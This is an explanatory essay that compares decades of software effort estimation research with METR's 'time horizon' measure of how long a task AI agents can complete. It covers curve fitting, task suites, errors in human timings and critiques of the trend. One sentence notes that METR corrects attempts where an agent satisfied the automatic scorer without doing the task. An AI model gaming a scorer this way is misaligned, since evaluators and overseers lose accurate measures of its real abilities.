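# What software effort estimation teaches about measuring and forecasting the length of tasks AI agents can complete

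## Two ways of putting a length on a task

Software effort estimation is the practice of predicting how much working time a piece of software will take to build. Companies need these estimates to set prices, assign staff and promise delivery dates, and since the 1960s researchers have studied how to produce them and why they are so often wrong. A related measure now tracks the capability of AI agents, which are language models equipped to carry out work in many steps on a computer, for instance by running commands and by writing and testing code. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025. An agent's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agent completes about half the time. Forecasters extrapolate the growth of time horizons to guess when agents will manage projects that take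 people weeks or months.

METR's researchers took their statistics from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and little from software estimation. But both METR's work and software estimation rely on the hours a person spends on a task, and there are sixty years of documented problems with using those hours.

### Effort, duration, estimate and overrun

Effort is the working time a task takes. It is measured in person-hours for small tasks and person-months for projects. The length of a person-month is a convention. Barry Boehm's 1981 cost model uses 152 hours, while METR's researchers use 167. Duration is the calendar time from start to finish, including nights, holidays, waiting for a colleague's review and days spent on other work. A job of twelve person-months lasts about a year if one programmer does it. Three programmers will probably need more than four months, because they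 have to divide the work and keep each other informed. Frederick Brooks made this point central to *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), and warned that adding people to a late project makes it later.

Strictly speaking, an estimate is a prediction of effort made before the work is done. People also use the word for a bid meant to win a contract or a target meant to motivate a team, and these can differ from the actual effort even if nobody predicted badly. The overrun is the amount by which actual effort exceeds the estimate, as a share of the estimate. If a developer estimates 100 person-hours and spends 130, the overrun is 30%. A task can't come in more than 100% under its estimate, but it can go over by any amount, so a few very large overruns can dominate an average.

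### A short history of software estimation

The System Development Corporation, a RAND Corporation spin-off that programmed the American air defence system, made the first large attempt to estimate software effort statistically. In the mid-1960s its researchers gathered data on 169 programming projects, recorded about a hundred attributes of each, and used linear regression to find a formula for effort. The formula adds weighted ratings to a constant of about minus 34 person-months. A project rated zero on every attribute therefore gets a negative estimate, and choosing assembly language over a higher-level language adds seven person-months whatever the program's size. Boehm later concluded that the influences on effort do not combine by simple addition.

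Researchers spent much of the following two decades working out how to measure a program's size. Lines of code are easy to count once a program exists, but the estimate is needed earlier, and the same function takes more lines in one language than in another. In 1979, Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed counting what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the files it keeps, and combining the counts into "function points". Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) presented the Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), which was fitted to 63 completed projects. In this model, effort rises as a power of program size, and multipliers adjust the result for the team, the product and the tools.

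Most companies never relied on such models and instead asked an experienced person for an estimate. From about 2000, Magne Jørgensen, at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, led a long series of experiments on this kind of estimation. Developers estimated the same specification under different conditions, so the researchers could see how much irrelevant information changed their estimates. In 2003, Kjetil Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed surveys of the industry, which mostly reported average effort overruns of between 30 and 40%.

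### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each test task and times them. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. For attempts of one hour and four hours, it is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Each professional works alone and without long interruptions, so human time measures effort in the sense used above.

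The agents then attempt the same tasks. A language model cannot act on a computer by itself, so METR runs it inside a "scaffold", a program that gives the model tools and returns their output to it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models ran in the same METR scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. An agent's behaviour varies by chance, so one attempt would be weak evidence of its success rate. Each agent made about eight attempts at each task in the original study, and METR later settled on six.

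Every attempt must count as a success or a failure. Many tasks are already pass-or-fail, but for those with graded scores, the researchers set a threshold at human level. For the longest machine-learning tasks in the original suite, all rated at eight hours, the threshold is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the agent satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task, and correct those scores by hand.

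What remains is a curve for each agent that relates its probability of success, p, to the human time of the task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. Each time the task doubles in length, log₂(t) rises by one, so β is the amount by which the log-odds fall with each doubling, and α sets their general level. A statistical program finds the α and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues write the right side as β(log h − log t), with the horizon h replacing α as an unknown, which describes the same curve. Tasks from large groups of similar tasks count for less in the fit, so that no group dominates it.

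The 50% horizon is the task length t at which the right side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Take an invented agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and measure t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2^7 = 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 2^(2.81/0.6), or about 26 minutes. Its predicted success rate is 92% on an 8-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task, and 24% on an eight-hour task. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. Here it is about five, which is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, corresponding to a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. An agent with a lower β, and so a flatter curve, could have the same 50% horizon but be far less dependable on short tasks.

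The method assumes that the time a task takes a person is a fair guide to how hard it is for agents. This was mostly true in the original data. METR's announcement of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that the models of that time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that took over about four hours. Across all models, a linear fit to the logarithm of human time explained about four fifths of the variation in average success rates.

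The straight line holds less well in detail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks using a flexible curve instead of the line. They found that difficulty for the agents hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

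Individual tasks also scatter widely around the curve. METR first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot, rather than even odds on each task. A standard psychometric model would estimate each task's difficulty from the agents' own results. METR instead bases difficulty on how long the task takes people, which is somewhat less accurate but gives a unit that people can picture.

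### What the horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, explains that it does not mean the agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial. Running for a whole day and then failing would not raise an agent's horizon.

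Repetition doesn't make a task long either. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. The long tasks METR has in mind are those whose later steps depend on what earlier ones turned up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. A project manager, however, would count the thousand problems as a thousand person-hours of effort that someone has to pay for.

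The hours are also those of a skilled person who is new to the material. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and says that someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure does not carry over to all intellectual work.

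### The task suites

A horizon depends on the task suite, the fixed collection of tasks from which METR calculates it. The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, METR's earlier set of software tasks, supplied 97, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, the "software atomic actions", take a person one to 30 seconds, and the researchers wrote them because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer. One of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to rewrite a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the human time was a researcher's estimate.

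By the end of 2025 the best agents were completing too many of the tasks for the suite to distinguish well between them. In January 2026 METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53 others, giving 26 of the revised tasks a new human time. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14 in the first version.

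Changing the task suite changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Changes to the testing software contributed a little, but METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

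The larger suite also soon reached its limits. When METR added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Two months earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there are few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guessed than measured.

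*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) extended the suite again. It added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Two of the new tasks call for judgement that no program can score. In one, the agent designs a new test of AI systems, which METR's researchers grade, and in the other it rates philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. It also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

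### Time as the answer and time as the given

An estimator predicts how long a task will take from features such as its size, the programming language and the people available. When the work is finished, the actual effort shows how good the prediction was. A time-horizon measurement instead treats the time a person would need as known and uses it to predict whether an agent will succeed. The agent's success or failure tests that prediction, but it doesn't show whether a person would really have needed, for example, eight hours.

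An error in human time therefore carries over into the horizon, and its effect depends on whether it is consistent or random. If every recorded time were half the true one, correcting the error would move the whole curve one doubling to the right and raise the invented agent's horizon from 128 minutes to 256. Every other agent's horizon would double too, so the doubling time (how long the best models take to double their horizon) wouldn't change. Random errors, too high for some tasks and too low for others, weaken the measured relation between time and success, which flattens the curve and exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

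Errors that grow with the length of the task are worse for a forecast. Suppose the recorded times are correct for one-hour tasks, 1.5 times the true length for 8-hour tasks, and 2.25 times the true length for 64-hour tasks. If the true horizon of models rose from 1 hour to 64, the measured horizon would rise from 1 hour to 144. That is a little over seven doublings instead of six, so the doubling time would look about a sixth shorter than it is.

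*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested some of this on METR's own data by dropping the assumption that human times are known exactly. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring about the trend, though ErnestScribbler notes that the available data were not enough to tell whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does.

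The two practices differ least for very long tasks, where the forecasts now depend most on the difference. Nobody has measured how long most of these tasks take a person, so somebody has to look at the task and estimate it. This is software effort estimation, but the procedure then treats the estimate as data. The estimate also misses the usual correction, because as a rule no person goes on to do the work and reveal the overrun.

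| Step | Software effort estimation | Time-horizon measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the work | Specification, reduced to a size measure such as function points | Written task with a fixed way of scoring it |
| Obtain a time | Predict the effort with a model or an expert's judgement | Time people on the task, or estimate if it is too long |
| Fit a curve | Effort against size, over completed projects | Success against human time, for each agent |
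| Compare with the outcome | Actual effort, giving the overrun | The agent's successes and failures; an estimated human time usually goes unchecked |
| Use the result | Price, staffing and delivery date of one project | Trend in horizons over release dates, extended into the future |

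## Choosing a measure of task size

To estimate the effort a program will take, an estimator first needs a measure of how big it will be. The measure has to be available early, different people should arrive at about the same number, and effort should rise with it in a regular way. Software researchers have tried several measures since the 1960s, and each fails at least one of these tests. Time-horizon measurement uses human time in a similar way, but to predict an agent's success instead of effort.

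### Lines of code and COCOMO

Even for a finished program, the number of lines depends on what counts as a line. Connolley (1990), in *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability*, noted that no standard definition existed and that one author had collected eleven ways of counting. People disagreed, for example, about whether to include comments. The count also depends on the programming language and on who writes the program. Suppose one programmer solves a problem in 400 lines and 20 hours, and a colleague solves it in 150 lines and 15 hours. The slower programmer appears twice as productive, at 20 lines an hour against 10.

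A model based on lines of code also needs them before they exist, so the estimator has to guess its main input. COCOMO, Boehm's 1981 model, is the best-known example. It turns thousands of lines of code (KLOC) into person-months:

effort = a · KLOC^b

Boehm set a at 2.4 and b at 1.05 for small teams writing a familiar kind of program. For software under tight constraints from hardware, regulations or other systems, the values are 3.6 and 1.20.

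| Program size | Effort with a = 2.4, b = 1.05 | Effort with a = 3.6, b = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 27 person-months (371 lines per month) | 57 person-months (175 lines per month) |
| 100,000 lines | 302 person-months (331 lines per month) | 904 person-months (111 lines per month) |

With an exponent of 1.05, a program ten times as long takes about 11 times the effort, and with 1.20 it takes about 16 times. An error in estimated length causes a roughly proportional error in estimated effort. If the program turns out 30% longer than expected, effort is 32% higher with the smaller exponent and 37% higher with the larger one.

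Researchers have long disputed whether b exceeds 1. Large projects need more coordination, as Brooks argued, which would raise b. But every project also takes some fixed effort, such as setting up tools and learning the customer's business, and a large project spreads that effort over more code. Rajiv Banker and Chris Kemerer (1989) analysed eight sets of project data and concluded that both effects occur, with productivity rising up to some size and falling beyond it. Barbara Kitchenham (2002) found that researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from much the same data because they had analysed it differently.

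Jørgensen and Kitchenham (2012) showed how easily this happens. Suppose effort is proportional to size, but both are recorded with noise, and the logarithms of the recorded values have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. A regression that predicts effort from size makes effort proportional to size^0.8 (b = 0.8), so large projects look efficient. A regression that predicts size from effort makes size proportional to effort^0.8. Effort is then proportional to size^1.25, so large projects look wasteful. The same projects can therefore give either answer, depending on which variable the analyst chooses to predict. Noise in the human times flattens METR's success curves in the same way.

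### Function points

An analyst can count function points from a specification, before any code exists. The analyst lists the program's inputs, outputs, inquiries (requests that look something up without changing it), internal files and links to other programs' files, and rates the complexity of each as low, average or high. A printed report that draws five data items from two files, for instance, is an output of average complexity and earns five points. Finnie, Wittig and Desharnais (1997), in *Reassessing Function Points*, give a small example:

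| Component | Number | Points each | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, low complexity | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Outputs, average complexity | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Outputs, high complexity | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Internal files, average complexity | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Link to another program's file, high complexity | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 89 |

The analyst then scores the whole system from 0 to 5 on each of 14 characteristics, such as how heavily it relies on data communication. The multiplier for the point count is 0.65 plus a hundredth of the total score. A total of 40 gives a multiplier of 1.05, which turns 89 points into about 93.

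An estimator still has to convert the points into hours. Finnie and colleagues analysed 299 projects from 17 organisations, whose developers delivered 0.071 unadjusted points per hour on average. At that rate the 89-point system would take about 1,250 hours. But the rate ranged from 0.008 to 0.696, and at those extremes the same system would take about 11,000 hours or about 130. Finnie and colleagues fitted six formulas for predicting effort to 249 of the projects and tested them on the other 50. The best formulas came within 25% of the actual effort on only 20 of the 50, and the formulas' average errors ranged from 62% to 123%.

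Part of the problem is the weights, which Albrecht set by "trial and debate". Projects with a large share of inquiries delivered far fewer points per hour than the rest, but if the weights were right, the mix of components would not affect that rate. Kitchenham and Kansala (1993), in *Inter-item correlations among function points*, found that the components are correlated with each other, so the total partly counts the same thing twice. In their data, two of the components predicted effort about as well as the whole count. *Specification-based software sizing* covers 19 systems from one company, where function counts alone explained less than half of the variation in effort.

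Critics also suspected that two people would count the same system differently. Graham Low and Ross Jeffery (1990) gave 22 experienced counters two small specifications, and their counts had standard deviations of 46% and 34% of the average. But the counters had apparently not received a common set of rules, and one organisation's counts were unusually erratic.

Connolley ran a larger test on real systems. Staff at 25 organisations counted their employers' systems, which averaged 582 function points. For 29 systems, two people counted independently under the same rules. Their counts deviated by an average of 10.5% from the mean of the pair, so two counters typically differed by about 21%. They disagreed far more about the parts of the count, with deviations of 47.5% for links to other programs' files and 35% for inquiries. Connolley thought that people often put the same component under different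 headings, which changes the subtotals more than the total. Kemerer supervised this work as a master's thesis at MIT and published a field experiment on the reliability of function points in 1993.

The two people in each of Connolley's pairs worked for the same organisation and probably shared some habits, so people from different organisations might agree less. But a 21% difference is small compared with an 87-fold range in productivity. People can agree quite well on a system's function point count and still have little idea how long the work will take.

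### Kemerer's test of four models

Albrecht had tested function points on projects at IBM, and Boehm had fitted COCOMO to the projects in his book. In *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (1986, better known from its 1987 journal version), Kemerer tested both, along with the commercial models SLIM and ESTIMACS, on 15 finished projects from a different company, an American consulting firm. The projects were mostly business systems written in COBOL and averaged about 200,000 lines. SLIM and COCOMO estimate effort from lines of code, while ESTIMACS and the function-point model estimate it from what the program does.

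Kemerer first ran the models as published and expressed the gap between estimated and actual effort as a share of the actual effort. The next step was calibration, which here meant fitting a straight line from each model's estimates to the actual figures. Connolley's thesis lists the results model by model:

| Model | Average error as published | Variation in effort explained after calibration |
|---|---|---|
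| SLIM | 772% | 88% |
| COCOMO (several versions) | 581–610% | 53–68% |
| Function points | 103% | 55% |
| ESTIMACS | 85% | 13% |

An estimate can't fall short of the actual effort by more than 100%, so errors of 600% or 700% mean that SLIM and COCOMO greatly overestimated it. Yet SLIM, the worst model as published, was the best after calibration. Its estimates rose and fell with the actual effort but were on the wrong scale, which fitting a straight line corrects. ESTIMACS had the smallest errors before calibration, but its estimates showed almost nothing about which projects would take more work than others.

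The calibrated figures are not error rates. They also make all four models look better than they are, because Kemerer tested each fitted line on the same 15 projects that had produced it. SLIM and COCOMO had a further advantage because their counts of lines of code came from the finished programs instead of being guessed. Kemerer concluded that a company needs records of its own past projects before it can use such a model. In *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, Boehm and colleagues later conceded that COCOMO had run into increasing difficulty with business software, and they set out a new version.

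### Story points

Many software teams now measure task size in a unit specific to the team. A team picks a piece of work it knows well, gives it perhaps three "story points", and rates new work by comparison, usually on a scale with widening gaps such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. After a few weeks the team knows how many points it completes in a fortnight. If it completes about 30, then 120 points of waiting work should take about eight weeks.

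Another team could give the same work 300 points and finish it just as quickly. The points have no meaning outside the team, and even inside it they can drift, for example if a manager wants more points per fortnight and the team rates everything a little higher. This does little harm if the team only uses the points to plan the next few weeks, but it makes them useless for comparing tasks from different sources.

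### Does each doubling of human time add the same difficulty?

Human time measures every task in the same unit, although people differ in how much they get done in an hour. Like a line count, it isn't known for certain until someone has done the work. Kemerer's results suggest checking how closely human time tracks the difficulty of tasks for agents. A loose relationship, or one that is closer at some lengths than at others, would be a more serious problem for the trend in time horizons than a wrong scale, which would do little harm.

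METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time lowers an agent's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's data. Their starting point was a version of the formula in which all the systems share one slope, since it had predicted results better than METR's original. They then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

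Each system has its own α, which represents its ability, while all systems share β and the function f. f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend but never falls as tasks get longer. METR had tried splines without improving on the straight line, probably because it fitted a separate one for each system.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted an item-response model, a psychometric model that gives each task its own difficulty. The model uses f to set a task's expected difficulty from its human time, then adjusts it up or down based on the AI systems' results. Similar tasks share part of this adjustment. The model also accounts for the fact that repeated runs of a system on the same task tend to give the same result. Systems succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of the tasks they attempted, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent, so six runs on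 one task provide much less information than one run on each of six different tasks.

To compare the curves, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had held out each group once. They scored the predictions with four rules, two for the whole success curve and two for the horizons around 50% and 80%. They applied each rule with three ways of weighting the task families, and both new models beat the straight line on all 12 of the resulting scores.

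The improvement came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. These horizons fall in a range, from about 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks in METR's suite are barely harder for AI systems. A typical 25-minute task is almost as easy for them as a typical 3-minute one. For the strongest systems, the new curves are nearly the same as the old one.

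So a doubling of the time horizon represents less improvement on some parts of the scale than on others. When a system's horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15, almost two doublings, its chance of completing a task of any given length improves much less than it would with two doublings elsewhere.

This affects METR's published trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item-response model and found that they matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), a closer match than their own corrected horizons gave. They attribute this to METR's straight line, which is fitted to a system's results at every task length, so a flat stretch over some lengths has little effect on the system's overall standing. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability, even though the minutes in the middle of its axis are somewhat inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian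 do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Forecasts depend on the shape of f beyond the longest tasks, which is still unknown. Suppose the horizon is 32 hours and the best agents' ability keeps improving at the rate that has so far doubled horizons every four months. If each further doubling of task length adds as much difficulty as before, the horizon reaches a person-month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months. It takes 19 months if each doubling adds twice as much difficulty, and less than five if it adds half as much. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that the line stays straight, and the existing data can't settle whether it does.

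Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises a broader objection that would apply even if f were perfectly straight. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds that absurd and suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. A mathematics student might need weeks for a problem that a professor solves in an hour, but few would say that the professor is a hundred times better at mathematics. On this view, steadily doubling horizons reflect steady gains in ability. Lewis also notes that an agent's horizon can be estimated quite well from the share of METR's tasks it completes, which rises by about six percentage points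 with each doubling of the horizon.

This matters a great deal to anyone who reads the chart as showing a rapid rise in intelligence. It matters less to someone asking when agents will be able to do month-long projects, because that question is already about hours. To answer it, they need to know how agents' success depends on the time a task takes a human, whatever the growing quantity is called.

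### Where human time predicts poorly

In METR's suite, human time predicts success well overall. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng tested whether the same method works on nine benchmarks from different fields. They measured the strength of the relation by β, the fall in the log-odds of success with each doubling of task length. If β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, they considered the relation too weak for a meaningful time horizon. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. On METR's own tasks, β averaged about 0.6, which means each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

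Human time was strongly related to model success on competitive programming problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it seemed to matter for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the set was small and covered a narrow range of times. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, Kwa and Cheng had to assume METR's slope, so those results can't be used to test the relation.

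On questions about videos, success depended only weakly on the video's length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger relation, Kwa and Cheng ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video are needed for the answer. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling in the length of those parts, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

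But nobody had timed people on these questions. The task lengths were the lengths of the videos, and someone with a video player can skip to the right place in far less time than it takes to watch the whole video. METR therefore treats this case as a warning against using substitutes for human time. Price was also a poor substitute on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to what the jobs paid.

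*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge, because it does use the time that people need. It uses about 12,000 concrete examples based on 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Forty-one language models produced answers, and people with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 and reported how long the task would take a person. A rating of 7 or more, meaning that a manager could use the answer without edits, counted as success.

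Longer tasks in this survey were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found a fall of 1.08, four times as steep, in METR's original data. In Kwa and Cheng's units, the survey's fall of 0.27 is a β of about 0.08 per doubling of human time. This is far below their cut-off of 0.25, so under METR's own rule the survey should not be used to calculate a time horizon.

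The equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models together gives a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 100 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks that take about three seconds, whereas METR's 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of about five. Such a flat curve also makes doubling times hard to interpret, because a small rise in success rates greatly increases the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while failure rates fell at a pace that would halve them in 2.2 to 2.8 years, and both figures describe the same improvement. With the slope from METR's data, the same rise in success rates would have given a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to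 report the change in success rates.

Three things could have contributed to the shallow slope, but none seems to explain it fully. Errors in the times people reported would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Removing the very short tasks in METR's suite, which the survey lacks, only reduces METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Mixing weak and strong models could also flatten a curve, but the curves for single models were mostly just as shallow.

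Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work is the more likely reason for the difference. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, while the survey covers work such as management and teaching, where many answers are acceptable. The slope differed between occupations, and in about half of the 22 job families it was indistinguishable from zero. But it was only 0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs, so METR's focus on software can't fully explain the difference between the studies.

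The form of the tasks probably matters too. Each prompt in the survey contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words without opening files or running programs. If someone spends most of the 20 hours a report takes on finding the facts, a prompt that supplies those facts removes most of the work. An agent on a long METR task still has to find things out, and its mistakes can accumulate. The survey is therefore good evidence that human time predicts little about short written answers, whatever the occupation, but weaker evidence about agents that have to carry out a whole job.

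### Why keep human time anyway

Instead of human time, a forecaster could track an abstract ability score, such as the one from Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model or the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index combines results from many benchmarks, including ones where nobody knows how long the tasks take people. But an index score of 150 has no meaning by itself, whereas most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in eight hours. A company can also compare those hours with what it pays in wages.

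An abstract score also doesn't solve the problem of unequal steps. Lewis points out that the distances between models on Epoch's index depend on the curve its designers assume between ability and benchmark scores. A different curve could fit the results about as well and space the models differently. Researchers can at least check steps in human time against something outside the statistical model, which is how Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch.

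They recommend keeping the time horizon and publishing the fitted curve from time to difficulty beside it, so that readers can see where doubling the horizon reflects little change in difficulty. They also suggest checking human time as a measure in each new field before using it, and they doubt that it will be the best measure for robots. The case for using it on METR's software tasks is fairly strong. Human time predicts AI systems' results well over most of the range, and unlike function points, it doesn't need a committee to set the weights. But somebody has to do each task, which is expensive for tasks of a week or more.

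## Timing people on the tasks

METR's original study used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours, or about 15 person-months, but the timed tasks of a minute or more had only three or four successful attempts each on average. A task's human time therefore depends on a few people and on METR's rules about which attempts count and how to combine them. Some other defensible rules would have made every horizon noticeably longer or shorter.

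### Who attempts the tasks

For the HCAST tasks, METR hired outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Kwa and colleagues, these professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The participants worked in the same computer environment as the agents but without AI tools, and METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating. They earned a bonus for completing a task and another for being faster than other participants.

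Kwa and colleagues think the people timed were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the tasks look shorter. But the people timed also knew less about the material than an employee would, which slowed them down. The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been even faster, as METR acknowledged nine months after the study.

On the RE-Bench problems, all rated at eight hours, METR asked people for the best score they could reach and let them use AI tools. This may have raised the threshold that agents have to meet. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different set of machine learning tasks, defines human time as what a median AI researcher would need without AI. If the researcher could use AI, the tasks would take less time and the same agent would get a shorter horizon. However, the human times in that analysis are a language model's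 estimates, not measurements of researchers at work.

The eight-hour rating can greatly affect a single model's estimated horizon. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. This was mainly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench, where METR had chosen the human time instead of measuring it.

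METR timed its own staff on the tasks that take only a few seconds, using a web page built for this because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. Three or four people attempted each task. METR dropped any task that more than one of them failed, which left 66 of the original 71.

Part of the recorded time has little to do with a task's difficulty. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 10-minute task could therefore contain anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half minutes of actual work. This may help explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. People also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how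 to forward a network port, which the models usually knew.

### How much programmers differ

The most famous figure for the difference between programmers, 28 to 1, comes from an experiment by Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant (1968) at the System Development Corporation. They tested whether programmers debug faster at a terminal connected to the computer than when they hand in a program and wait for the results. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one for algebra and one for finding a way through a maze. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6. Books on software management repeated this ratio for decades as the difference between bad and good programmers.

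*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) points out that the 28:1 ratio compares people who worked under different conditions. Some had a terminal and others did not, and they did not all use the same programming language. The ratio also compares the slowest person with the fastest, so it grows with the number of people in the experiment. If working times are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and about two thirds of people fall within a factor of two of the median, the slowest of four people will typically take about 4 times as long as the fastest. With 12 people the ratio is about 10, and with 100 it is about 32, even though the underlying variation among programmers is the same.

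Prechelt instead used data from many experiments to compare the typical time of the slowest quarter of a group with that of the fastest quarter. The ratio was often between two and three and rarely exceeded four. This is far below 28, but it is still a large difference for anyone who has to set a price or a delivery date.

Even these ratios overstate the stable differences between people, because someone who is slow on one task may be quick on the next. In *The End to the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, William Nichols (2019) separated these two effects using records from a training course in which 494 programmers each wrote the same ten programs. Only about half of the variation in their effort came from consistent differences between programmers. The rest came from the same person doing relatively well on one program and badly on another.

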